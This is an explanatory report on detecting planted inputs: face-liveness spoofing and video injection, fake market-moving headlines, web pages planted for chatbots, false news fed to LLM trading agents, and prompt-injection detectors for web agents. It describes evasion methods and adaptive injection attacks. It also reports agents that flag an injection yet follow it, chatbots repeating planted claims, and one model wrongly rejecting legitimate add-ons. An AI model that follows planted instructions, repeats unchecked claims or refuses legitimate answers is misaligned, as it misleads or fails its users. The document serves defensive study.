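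### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

Ngan and colleagues tested passive software from 45 developers on images that NIST had kept secret, including about 20,000 images of nine kinds of attack. All nine kinds were publicly documented, so developers could have prepared for them. NIST named only three of the kinds it used, and software from several developers detected those three well. NIST did not name the other six because it wanted to discourage developers from tuning their software to the test.

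The table shows the share of impersonation attacks accepted when each algorithm rejected 1 percent of genuine images.

| Kind of attack | Best algorithm | Tenth best |
|---|---|---|
| Photo on paper or a tablet, edges usually visible | 0% | 0.8% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide the edges | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% |
| Undisclosed, type 7 | 1.2% | 42% |
| Undisclosed, type 1 | 7% | 47% |
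| Undisclosed, type 4 | 13% | 59% |

The tenth-best algorithm beat about 70 others, so most algorithms did very poorly on the undisclosed kinds. A good score can also mislead, partly because some algorithms had probably learned to rely on the edge of the paper or the hands holding it. One of the four that caught every photo in the first row wasn't among the ten best on the zoomed photos, where the edges were out of view.

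Evasion was harder to detect. Only 27 algorithms attempted it, and the best of them missed 62 percent of the type 4 attacks. Many algorithms did better with video than with a single picture. When Ngan and colleagues added the scores of four of the more accurate algorithms, the combined score detected every kind of impersonation better than the best single algorithm did.

### Trials with live volunteers

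The US Department of Homeland Security tests commercial products with volunteers at a site in Maryland, because stored images cannot show how a system handles people who hold the phone badly or give up. In its 2024 trial, 661 people took selfies, according to *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* from the trade news site Biometric Update. Testers also carried out more than 1,200 attacks, sorted into three classes from A, the simplest, to C, which requires special equipment.

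The department wanted both error rates below 3 percent. None of the six active systems met this limit for genuine users. Their BPCER ranged from 3.5 to 58.6 percent, depending on the system and phone. They did better against attacks, with 10 of 12 combinations of system and phone type meeting the limit for class A and 6 for classes B and C. Nine of the 15 passive systems met the limit for genuine users.

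Error rates varied widely between vendors and between age groups. Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment* reports that the median error rate on printed photos and screens was 2 percent, but that one system got 88 percent of them wrong. The active systems failed 9 percent of genuine users aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent of those aged 46 and over.

Lighting also affects how often detection systems reject genuine users. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, tested nine passive commercial systems on genuine selfies from 634 volunteers, using three phone models. The vendors had tuned their systems to reject 1 percent of genuine users (a BPCER of 1 percent). In office light, with a staff member guiding each volunteer, seven systems stayed below 3 percent on all three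 phones. When an app guided the volunteers and took the picture automatically, four did. In near darkness, with staff guidance, only one did. Another system rejected nobody in office light, but in the dark it rejected 66 percent of people on an iPhone 14 and 4 percent on a Samsung Galaxy S22.

These were all genuine users, but the errors can also weaken security. Howard and colleagues point out that an operator who gets complaints may loosen the threshold, and the system will then miss more attacks, even in good light.

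### The 2025 results

The department repeated the exercise in 2025 with six active and 12 passive systems, and the results became public in March 2026. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* reports that three of the active systems accepted few enough attacks to meet the department's requirement. Only one of the 12 passive systems did, and only two others came close. The results don't name the vendors, but some identified themselves:

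| System | Attacks accepted | Genuine people rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Identy.io (active) | 0% | 6% |
| Idemia (active) | 3.3% | 4.8% |
| Paravision (passive) | 1.7% | Under 0.5% |

Vendors with poor results have little reason to disclose them, so this table shows the best systems. Even among these, the system that stopped every attack exceeded the 5 percent limit for errors on genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Paravision's figures show that a passive system can do well on both measures.

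The best choice also depends on the expected attack. The vendor Aware entered an active system and a passive one. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, the active system stopped every attack in classes A and B, and the passive system stopped every attack in class C. The passive system still accepted too many attacks overall.

It is hard to tell how much the field improved between the trials, because the maximum share of genuine users a system could reject rose from 3 to 5 percent. Idemia's active system stopped every attack in 2024 but not in 2025, so a perfect score in one trial does not guarantee another in the next. The attacks may have become harder to detect, or the company may have changed its software or threshold.

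### Video that bypasses the camera

In a remote check, the attacker controls the phone or computer. They can install a *virtual camera*, a program that appears to other software as a camera but supplies video from a file or another program. Supplying video this way is called an *injection attack*. The video can be a recording of the victim or a live face swap, in which software replaces the attacker's face with the victim's as the attacker moves.

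A check for physical objects can miss an injected face because nobody has printed it or displayed it on a screen in front of a lens, so the picture contains no paper edge, dots or wavy bands. Asking the person to turn their head doesn't help much by itself either, since a live face swap copies the attacker's movements. NIST excluded injection from its evaluation. Video calls are also exposed. The US Department of Homeland Security, which conducts some immigration interviews online, warns that common video-call programs let a participant substitute a virtual camera without the others noticing, according to Biometric Update's *DHS fears digital injection attacks, seeks solution to secure live video streams*.

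Challenges can still help by making the face swap more difficult. Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 with live face swaps, using six volunteers and two public face-swap programs. They scored the video with an existing deepfake detector that had not been trained on either program. Its AUC was 0.88 when people held still for two seconds, and 0.99 when averaged over a series of random actions, such as turning the head or smiling. Some of the improvement may come from having more video to average, because no single kind of action clearly beat holding still.

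One action, covering part of the face with a hand, made detection worse, lowering the AUC against the program FaceFusion from 0.91 to 0.84. Firc and colleagues had switched on a FaceFusion setting that leaves objects in front of the face unaltered. This may have caused the drop, but they didn't test the program without it. The complete system accepted 2 of the 72 attacks (an APCER of 2.8 percent) and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions (a BPCER of 11.1 percent). With so few sessions, both rates are rough.

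Another approach is to test the camera instead of the picture. *Virtual camera detection* (Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the identity-check vendor Verigram, tests a camera by requesting changes to its picture size and frame rate, including to unusual values, and measuring how it responds. In one comparison, a real camera took nearly 60 times as long as a virtual one to switch to a height of 640 pixels, because it had to adjust its hardware. When asked for a larger picture, the virtual camera stayed at 640 by 360 pixels, while the real camera went up to 1920 by 1080. The virtual camera's lower limit was probably a software setting that can be raised.

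Three models trained on such measurements from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 attacks all had AUCs above 0.9. The data make the task somewhat easier than it should be. For example, 225 of the 234 sessions on Linux computers were attacks, so a model could do well partly by recognising how cameras behave on Linux. Someone who knows the test could program a virtual camera to respond more slowly, or insert the video after the camera check.

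A phone's motion sensors offer another clue, because a handheld phone always moves slightly. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes checking for this movement, which may be missing when the video comes from a desktop computer imitating a phone. The paper also describes a European specification for testing injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, and European identity-proofing rules that require independent tests based on it. These tests are newer than those for photos and masks. In Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts*, Chris Allgrove of the test laboratory Ingenium says both the detectors and the standard tests are still maturing.

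### What happens after an alarm

At an automatic border gate, a suspicious result keeps the gate closed and sends the traveller to an officer, who can look at the person and the passport. The threshold determines how much work the officers get. If 20,000 genuine travellers use the gates in a day, 200 of them go to an officer at a BPCER of 1 percent, and 1,000 at 5 percent. At three minutes each, the officers spend 10 or 50 hours on these checks. Failed matches between face and passport add to this. Ngan and colleagues suggest that operators choose a BPCER that their staff can handle.

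A remote check usually has no officer nearby to deal with a failed attempt, as there is at a border. The service can instead ask the person to try again, pass the recording to a reviewer, or ask for a visit in person. Retrying is convenient for genuine users who were sitting in poor light, but *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) warns that attackers can also try repeatedly, cheaply and in private. If a system accepts 5 percent of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64 percent chance of getting through. Limiting attempts reduces this risk but also locks out some genuine users whom the detector wrongly rejects.

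### What an open street lacks

Developers made the most progress against photos, screens and masks. They know they have to detect these few familiar kinds of attack, and can collect thousands of examples. The high error rates on attacks that NIST did not disclose show how much detection depends on knowing the attacks and having examples of them. On a street, an attacker can compute a new adversarial patch for each model or choose a different object to alter.

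Face recognition also takes place in a controlled scene. NIST's images show one cooperative person near the centre of the picture with a neutral expression, and a phone app can prompt the user for better light or another attempt. A car has to deal with whatever is in front of it, often within seconds, and can't have the scene adjusted. Dim light alone made most of the systems in Howard and colleagues' study exceed their error limit, and driving also involves rain, glare, distance and movement.

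Face recognition's standard tests would be easier to transfer. The field has agreed ways to measure error rates, independent laboratories, and test images that developers never see. Researchers have published large collections of pictures with adversarial patches, but designers can train detectors on those pictures and then score well on them. A laboratory could film printed patches and altered signs on real roads, keep the recordings secret, and publish both error rates for each kind of attack.

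## Can a system that reads news and social media spot a planted story?

To a program that reads news, a false headline looks the same as a true one. The text has no visual signs of tampering, so detection has to rely on other evidence, such as who published the story, how it spread and whether anyone else can confirm it. There is least time to check in financial markets, where programs place orders within seconds of a headline.

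### Three false headlines

On April 23, 2013, at 1:07 p.m. Eastern time, hackers falsely reported on the Associated Press (AP) Twitter account that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The Dow Jones index fell from 14,697 to 14,554, about 1 percent, according to MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013). Wang and Saxena's *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) puts the S&P 500's loss at $136 billion within three minutes. AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes, and Twitter suspended the account after 15 minutes and about 4,000 retweets, according to ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013). By 1:45 p.m. the Dow was firmly up for the day, according to WYSU's *AP Twitter Account Hacked, Tweet About Obama Shakes Market* (2013).

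The trader Joe Saluzzi thought the market fell so quickly after the fake tweet almost certainly because of high-speed trading programs (Zarroli 2013, *Fake Tweet Causes Financial Markets To Drop*). The Week's *The AP Twitter hack* also points to software that monitors headlines. The speed fits that explanation, but neither article gives the number of orders that programs placed.

On May 22, 2023, a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, probably made with AI, spread on Twitter. The S&P 500 went from up 0.02 percent at 10:06 a.m. to down 0.15 percent three minutes later, according to Punching Up (2023). The fall reached about 0.3 percent, and the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023) called it possibly the first time an AI-generated image had moved the market. An analyst quoted by TRT World believed that trading machines had picked up the fake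 news. Snopes wrote only that the picture may have caused the dip, which is reasonable because the index often moves by 0.3 percent without any hoax.

The third case began with a real interview on April 7, 2025, when Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to President Trump, gave a noncommittal answer about a possible 90-day pause in tariffs (Czopek, 2025, *Trump official didn't confirm a tariff pause*). About two hours later, an X account with 800 followers posted that Trump was considering the pause, according to Euronews (2025). A minute later, "Walter Bloomberg", an account with more than 850,000 followers and no connection to Bloomberg News, posted the headline (NPR, 2025).

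Wealth Professional's *Fake headline sends Wall Street into US$2.4 trillion whiplash* describes what happened next. At about 10:15 a.m., a CNBC anchor read the headline aloud and said the channel would try to find its source. By 10:18, an employee had put it in the on-screen banner, mistakenly thinking that colleagues had confirmed it. At 10:20, Reuters distributed it, citing CNBC. The S&P 500 rose more than 7 percent and then lost nearly all the gain, according to Fortune (2025). NPR puts the swing in market value between 10:08 and 10:18 at $2.4 trillion, so much of the movement came before Reuters distributed the headline.

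These timelines show how people spread the headline, but not how much of the buying was automatic. The error may have been honest, since Axios' *Markets lurch on false Trump tariff pause report* (2025) traces it to one person's misreading of Hassett's comment. A program that reads headlines faces the same problem whether a false story is planted or a mistake.

### Pages planted for chatbots

Chatbots that search the web can repeat false claims from a planted page. In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain spent 20 minutes writing an article on his own site that named him the best hot-dog eater among technology journalists. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Google's AI search summaries were repeating the claim, but Anthropic's Claude was not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

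Planting a false story works best in a *data void*, a topic on which little reliable material exists. For *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) invented 56 harmless false claims, such as a reason why small aircraft at an air show were all red, and published one web page for each. They then asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about each claim in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone. Of the 504 answers, 31 percent used, cited or listed the planted page. The systems picked up pages on an established website far more often than pages on new sites, and never picked up pages that nobody had submitted to a search engine. They were most likely to pick up claims attached to breaking news.

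Only 27 percent of the answers that used or cited a planted page included any warning about it. This is in effect a detection rate, though a generous one, because even a phrase such as "not yet confirmed" counted as a warning. Sceptical questions raised the rate to 54 percent for ChatGPT and 29 percent for Gemini. Guerra and colleagues did not measure how often the chatbots attach such warnings to true claims.

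Audits of how often chatbots repeat political falsehoods give widely different results. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims 18 percent of the time in August 2024 and 35 percent a year later. Its *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28 percent for 11 chatbots in January 2026. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that only 5 percent of 416 answers supported claims from a network of pro-Kremlin sites. An earlier NewsGuard report on the same network had given a rate of 33 percent.

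Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticise the earlier report for using obscure prompts, not publishing all of them, and counting some answers that had flagged a claim as false. Their own test was small, with 13 prompts asked repeatedly. In it, links to the network appeared almost only when a question closely matched a story that mainstream outlets had not covered. They conclude that gaps in reliable coverage explain these links better than a deliberate campaign to influence chatbots. This distinction matters less for detection than it seems, because an attacker can look for such a gap or create one, as Guerra and colleagues did.

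In the most recent audit, in July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard asked six chatbots 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran. According to NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the chatbots debunked about three-quarters of them and failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Some warnings were easy to miss. Meta AI presented a fabricated report about Ukrainian soldiers as the work of a French magazine, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

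### Trading agents that read false posts

Several brokers now let customers connect their trading accounts to an *AI agent*, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions. Wang and Saxena tested how such an agent, built on the small model GPT-4o-mini, responds to fabricated news. The agent read prices and news for 15 US stocks and decided whether to buy, sell or hold. They added one false news item at a time and counted an attack as successful if the decision changed. When they repeated 150 decisions without a false item, none changed.

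False information changed 62 percent of the agent's decisions, while text containing orders for the agent changed 14 percent. Two short items, one about a chief executive's arrest and the other about a finance chief who had admitted inflating revenue, changed the decision on every stock in every run. Adding as many as 240 ordinary headlines to the feed made no difference.

The arrest story's success rate fell from 100 percent to zero when Wang and Saxena removed either the named source or the word "BREAKING." They tested each wording only five times, on a single stock, so the exact figures are uncertain. Real breaking news also names a source and sounds urgent, so a text-only filter that blocks stories with these features will block true reports too.

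Larger models caught some of the false items by comparing them with other data. GPT-4o ignored invented price indicators because they contradicted the real ones it had, but false facts about a company still changed 93 percent of its decisions. Its data contained nothing that could contradict a claim such as a secret arrest. The false company facts changed only 43 percent of GPT-5's decisions, but it did worse than GPT-4o on the invented indicators. All three models are well behind the best models of late 2026, so these rates may not hold for newer agents. Wang and Saxena argue that traders will prefer small, fast models anyway, because news loses its value within seconds or minutes.

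Dividing the work among several agents helped only in some arrangements. Attacks on a single agent succeeded 75 percent of the time. In the same test, the rate was 9 percent when three analyst agents reported to a fourth, which compared their views and passed a summary to the trader. When the analysts instead debated for two rounds, the rate was 74 percent. All three had read the same false item, and their discussion turned it into an apparent consensus. The arrangement with the fourth agent made the same decisions as the single agent on eight ordinary feeds. That is encouraging, but eight feeds are too few to establish a false alarm rate.

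*Contagion on the Trading Floor* (2026) describes a similar damping effect in another team of agents. As the share of negative false posts rose from 15 to 75 percent, the analyst that read them became steadily more pessimistic, but the team's combined view shifted far less.

The financial damage varies with how freely an agent can act. Yan, Mei and colleagues' *TradeTrap* (2025) simulated a month of trading. An agent that chose its own tools and actions earned 11.6 percent with real news and 7.8 percent with no news, but only 5.3 percent with coordinated fake news. An agent that followed a fixed sequence of steps earned 5.8 percent with the fake news and spread its money more widely. These figures cover one month of one market.

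### Does the account behave as usual?

The AP tweet came from a real account with a long record of accurate reporting, so a program that trusted sources by reputation would have trusted it. A program can also learn each account's usual posting times, sending software, language, topics and linked sites, then score how far a new message departs from that pattern. Egele, Stringhini and colleagues built such a detector, COMPA, and reported in *Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (2015) that it would have caught the AP hijacking.

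The method may raise a false alarm if a reporter posts from an unfamiliar phone at an odd hour. This can happen in a real emergency, when false alarms do a news reader the most harm. An attacker can also evade the method by studying the account first and imitating its habits, or by waiting until the owner's own software is available.

A takeover detector compares an account's posts with its past behavior, so it can't judge a new account. The first account to post the tariff headline had few followers and no link to an established outlet, which was a good reason to doubt it. But CNBC and Reuters soon repeated the headline, and their accounts and broadcasts showed nothing unusual for a detector to catch, because trustworthy publishers had made an honest mistake.

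### Records attached to pictures

For images, a *provenance record* can show where a file came from. The main standard is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera that supports C2PA calculates a *hash* of the picture, a short code that changes if the picture data change. It signs the hash and details such as the time with a secret key. Anyone can recalculate the hash and check the signature with the matching public key. Editing software can add a signed entry for each change.

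A valid record shows which device or company signed the file and that nobody has altered it since, but the caption can still be false. Someone could photograph a fake explosion on a screen with a genuine camera, or attach an old, correctly signed picture to a new event.

A missing record is weak evidence that a picture is fake as long as most genuine pictures have none. Suppose 10 percent of genuine news pictures carry a valid record and no fakes do. If a picture seemed 50 percent likely to be genuine beforehand, a missing record lowers that only to 47 percent. Screenshots and some websites also remove records from genuine files.

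AI companies can mark their output as AI-generated. According to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*, OpenAI uses both C2PA and SynthID, a watermark that Google developed, for the images its models generate, but chatbot text has no equivalent. A watermark can expose a picture made with a participating company's tool, but a hoaxer can choose a tool that adds none. A signed press release or company filing is the closest thing to a provenance record for news text, but Wang and Saxena point out that a signature proves where the text came from, not that it is true.

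### Accounts that post together

The pattern across many accounts may look suspicious even when each post looks normal. *Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media* (Pacheco, Hui and colleagues, 2021) describes a general method for finding such patterns. The researcher first chooses a trace that accounts leave, such as the links they share, the pictures they post or the times they are active. The researcher then calculates how similar each pair of accounts is on that trace and connects the pairs whose similarity is unusually high. Groups of connected accounts are suspected of coordinating.

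For example, suppose two accounts have each shared 20 links, and 15 of the links are the same. They have shared 25 different links between them, so their overlap is 15/25, or 60 percent. If two accounts with 20 links each had only one in common, their overlap would be 1/39, or about 3 percent. A threshold of 50 percent would connect only the first pair. Rare links should count for more than popular ones, because thousands of strangers may share the day's top story. Counting only links that both accounts shared within a few seconds of each other makes coincidence even less likely.

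Coordination doesn't prove deception, however. Local stations owned by one company publish the same text, fans organise campaigns, and news feeds repeat agency headlines automatically. Error rates are also hard to measure, since outsiders seldom know which accounts worked together. Platforms have better evidence, such as shared internet addresses and phone numbers, but trading programs and chatbots don't have access to it.

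Language models make coordinated posts harder for outsiders to spot. One operator can have a hundred accounts, each with its own interests and writing style, tell the same false story in different words, so comparing the wording will reveal little. The timing is harder to disguise, because an attacker who spreads the posts over several hours loses the surprise that moves a market. An attacker who plants web pages for chatbots to read doesn't need surprise and can publish them weeks apart.

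### The dispute over bots

Another approach is to check whether a program runs the account. Botometer, a widely used tool from Indiana University, scored Twitter accounts on features such as posting rhythm, language and followers. In *Online Human-Bot Interactions*, Varol, Ferrara and colleagues (2017) used an early version to estimate that 9 to 15 percent of active English-language accounts were bots.

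Other researchers doubt that such tools can judge accounts reliably. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False Positive Problem of Automatic Bot Detection in Social Science Research*, tracked Botometer's scores for 4,134 accounts already known to be bots or humans. The scores were imprecise, especially for German accounts, and varied enough over three months to move accounts across the threshold between human and bot. Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets for Twitter Bot Detection*, attribute the nearly perfect accuracy that is often published to how researchers gathered the accounts in the standard datasets. On most of these datasets, a few yes-or-no rules did almost as well as the best tools. Detectors trained on some datasets did poorly on others.

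Even a good bot detector would flag many people, because people outnumber bots. If one account in ten is a bot, a detector that catches 90 percent of bots and wrongly flags 5 percent of people will be wrong about one in three of the accounts it flags.

A bot label is also a poor guide to whether news is true. Many honest outlets post headlines automatically, and people can spread lies by hand. The AP tweet came from the agency's real account, which had been hijacked, and the tariff headline reached its largest audience through journalists. A bot score might help a system discount a crowd of supporting accounts, but it would not have shown whether the story was true in any of the three market cases.

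### What another source is worth

Checking a story against other sources can reveal that it is false even if the story itself shows no trace of manipulation. The check is more useful when those sources are independent, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates.

Suppose that a sudden, dramatic claim of some kind is true 1 percent of the time. An outlet reports 80 percent of the true claims and 5 percent of the false ones, so its report is 16 times likelier if the claim is true. Bayes' rule multiplies the initial odds by this ratio:

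odds after the report = odds before × 16

The initial odds are 1 to 99. One report raises them to 16 to 99, a probability of 16/115, or 14 percent. A report from a second independent outlet multiplies the odds by 16 again.

| Reports received | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 99 | 1% |
| One source | 16 to 99 | 14% |
| Two independent sources | 256 to 99 | 72% |
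| Three independent sources | 4,096 to 99 | 98% |
| Three copies of one source | 16 to 99 | 14% |

The copies add no evidence because they would appear whether the first report was right or wrong. The tariff headline spread through this kind of copying. Reuters cited CNBC, CNBC had picked the headline up from social media, and, according to Euronews, a deleted Walter Bloomberg post cited Reuters. A program that counted publishers would have found several confirmations. If it had traced the citations instead, it would have ended up back where it started without finding anyone who had checked with the White House.

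Coordinated accounts attack this calculation by making one source look like several. Suppose that for 1 in 100 false claims, someone arranges for all three sources to repeat it. Three independent errors are so rare that this arrangement now accounts for nearly all the false claims with three reports:

chance of three reports if false = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0101

chance of three reports if true = 0.80³ = 0.512

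The ratio falls from 4,096 to about 51, and the probability that the claim is true falls from 98 to 34 percent. If the attacker can add accounts at will, the ratio can't exceed 100, so the probability can't rise above about 50 percent, however many sources of the same kind agree.

Language models seem to detect plain repetition but not planted agreement between different sources. Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, inserted false pages into real search results for questions about health, money, law and computing, and measured how often 13 models recommended the attacker's product. The rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31 percent for Gemini 3 Flash. On Gemini 3 Flash, one planted source succeeded 39 percent of the time, two different ones 55 percent and three 77 percent. Repeating a single source three times made almost no difference.

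Luo and Chen (2026), in *One Polluted Page Is Enough*, saw the same increase when they replaced a real brand with an invented one in saved search results. One altered page fooled the most vulnerable of 12 models in 27 percent of cases, and three fooled it in 74 percent. The answers sometimes also mentioned approving user discussions that appeared on none of the pages, so a reader might see more agreement than the attacker had planted.

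Luo and Chen tried to filter out this false agreement with two filters based on consensus, which blocked fake brands but also suppressed 52 to 79 percent of legitimate recommendations. Ranking pages by credibility helped every model but removed only a sixth of the fakes. Telling the models to be sceptical made the commercial ones more vulnerable on average.

A model can also avoid being fooled by rejecting too much. Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. Claude accepted no fake add-on in ten attacks, but in eight of ten clean tests it wrongly denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were legitimate. GPT-5.4-mini made no such error in the clean tests, but it accepted the fake add-on in all ten attacks. These results come from only ten tests of each kind.

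It is easier to verify a story independently with sources that the attacker can't create. The system should be able to trace a report of an arrest at a company to a court record or a regulator's filing, and a claim about an interview to the recording. Missing evidence can also count against a story. A real explosion at the Pentagon would soon produce pictures from many angles, calls to the fire service and road closures. If none of these appear within several minutes, the system should judge the story less likely to be true, even if nobody has denied it yet.

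### The price of waiting

All these checks take time, and a true headline loses its trading value while a program waits. Suppose that acting at once earns 2 percent if the story is true and loses 1 percent if it is false. With p as the probability that it is true, the average result is:

2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1

Acting is profitable on average only if p is above one-third. At 14 percent, acting loses an average of 0.58 percent. If the trader waits until three independent sources confirm the story, and only a 0.5 percent gain remains by then, acting still earns an average of 0.46 percent. Waiting is better with these numbers, but a trader whose gain from a true story would be ten times the loss from a false one does better to act at once.

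The answer also depends on how reliable the first source is. A report from the AP's account is far more than 16 times likelier if the story is true than if it is false. If it is 10,000 times likelier, one report raises the story's probability from 1 to 99 percent. Hardly any trader would wait after that, and this trust made the account worth hijacking.

The real cases suggest that a delay helps only if it is long enough and the program is waiting for evidence with a separate origin. In 2013, a one-minute pause would have ended while the market was still falling, but AP staff disclosed the breach within ten minutes. In 2025, a program that waited for a major news agency would have had confirmation from Reuters at 10:20 and bought near the top. Wang and Saxena recommend agreement between unconnected feeds for this reason, but they did not test it. Trading firms also have legal duties that limit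 how they can automate such decisions.

Speed matters less for chatbots. If only one source has reported a breaking story, a chatbot can include that in the first sentence of its answer with little downside for the user.

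## Can AI agents recognise instructions planted in what they read or see?

An AI agent that shops, books trips or answers email has to read text written by strangers. Before each step, its software combines the developer's instructions, the user's task and whatever the agent has just read into one long input for the language model. Developers can label the strangers' text and train the model to give it less authority, but the model still has to infer which sentences to act on. Attackers can exploit this by planting instructions in the text, a technique called prompt injection.

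Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest television in an online shop, and a customer review contains an instruction for AI agents to sign in on another site before comparing prices. The page also contains legitimate commands, such as "add to basket", so a detector can't flag every command. It has to determine whether each one serves the user's task and whether its author has any right to give it. The same problem arises with emails, shared documents, pop-up windows, and a sheet of paper in front of a robot's camera.

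### Four places for a detector

A content detector examines the page, or a screenshot of it, before the agent does. An activation detector checks the model's internal values before and after it reads the page for a change that suggests a new task. An action guard compares each proposed click or message with what the user asked for. Developers can also add a warning to the agent's instructions and rely on the agent itself to recognise planted ones.

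| Position | Evidence | What it tends to miss | Result of a suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Text, code or screenshot | Requests that look ordinary | Can block the page and send an alert |
| Activations | Changes inside the model | Text computed to hide the change | Can stop the agent and send an alert |
| Action | The next step and the user's task | False answers, and harmful steps that seem to fit the task | Can hold the step and send an alert |
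| Agent's instructions | Whatever the model notices | Whatever the model accepts as legitimate | The agent may ignore the text silently |

A warning in the agent's instructions produces no separate alarm. If it works, the user gets the right television and may never learn that someone tried to interfere. The other three can notify the user or an administrator's security console, but designers don't always use them that way. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an action guard called DeAction. When it flags a step, it sends feedback to the agent, which then tries a different one. The paper also notes that attackers have evaded activation detectors by adding computed strings to the planted text.

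### Injections from real web pages

Researchers have usually written their own test attacks, which may differ from those on real websites. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (*BrowseSafe++*, 2026) instead started with pages that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. They asked three language models, twice each, whether each page contained an injection, and kept the pages that got at least four yes answers out of six. To protect privacy, they rewrote everything on these pages except the injection. They also made a copy of each page without the injection.

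The result is 38,675 pairs of pages, 32,187 of them with injections from real sites and the rest from an earlier collection. Because the two pages in a pair differ only in the injection, a detector can't score well by recognising suspicious topics or writing styles.

Chen and colleagues trained a small content detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of the pairs. The training adds a penalty to the usual classification loss:

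penalty = λ · log( 1 + exp( m − f(attacked page) + f(clean page) ) )

Here f is the detector's score, m is the margin by which the attacked page should outscore the clean one, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. With m at 0.5, scores of 3 for the attacked page and −2 for the clean one give a penalty of 0.01λ. If both pages score 3, the penalty is 0.97λ. The detector can't reduce the penalty by reacting to buttons and help texts that appear on both pages.

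The table shows results on the remaining pairs when each detector read the page's HTML. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy figures.

| Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 99% | 25% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80% | 4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 1.4% |

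The large general models can catch nearly every injection, but only by also flagging many harmless pages. On 1,000 pages with one injection among them, GPT-6 Astra would raise about 143 false alarms and BrowseSafe-Guard about 13. BrowseSafe-Guard is also cheaper, at about $0.18 per 1,000 pages compared with $19 to $181 for the leading general models.

Its advantage may shrink on pages from other sources, because its training and test pages come from the same collection. Pages from real sites entered that collection only if an existing classifier flagged them or they matched a list of suspicious phrases, so the test omits injections that escaped both. Attacks also change. Chen and colleagues counted 481 combinations of attack type, position on the page and goal by the end of 2025, and 614 by September 2026.

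Detection also depends on whether the agent reads a web page as HTML, simplified text, or a list of the page's elements and their labels. The open model GPT-OSS caught 74 percent of attacks in its best single format, and 88 percent when an alarm in any of the three counted. Checking all three takes little extra work, but it also gives the detector three chances to raise a false alarm.

### Recognising an injection and following it anyway

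Chen and colleagues also had 15 of the models work on the users' tasks on the attacked pages. A separate model judged that the agents followed the planted instruction, at least partly, in 11,035 cases. In 74 percent of these, the agent's own model had correctly flagged the page when its only job was to look for attacks.

Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20 percent of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 16 percent and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6 percent. These figures include minor compliance, such as adopting a tone that only the injection requested. The agent's instructions also told it to carry out every step without pausing for confirmation, which discouraged it from asking the user about a suspected trick.

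This gap is a good reason to run detection as a separate step, even with the same model. A system that relies on the agent to report attacks during a task will miss attacks that the model can recognise. However, the separate step produces false alarms of its own, and some models don't always give an answer. Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 42 percent of the attacked HTML pages and 18 percent of the clean ones. If the software counts a refusal as an alarm, refusals alone will cause false alarms on nearly one in five clean pages.

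### Attackers who revise their text

All these results come from tests with fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 defences against prompt injection and *jailbreaks* (attempts by users to override a model's rules) by adapting their attacks to each one. Their methods included automated search, reinforcement learning and human-guided exploration.

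Chen and colleagues built a similar test from their collection. Their program first tries the original injection on an agent. If that fails, language models examine what the agent did and rewrite the injection, for up to 64 attempts in total. The table shows the share of 1,024 tasks on which the attack succeeded. The last column excludes attacks that only change the agent's answer and counts only those meant to change something else, such as by sending a message or altering a file.

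| Agent | Original injection | Up to 64 attempts | Up to 64 attempts, changes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 31% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65% | 29% |
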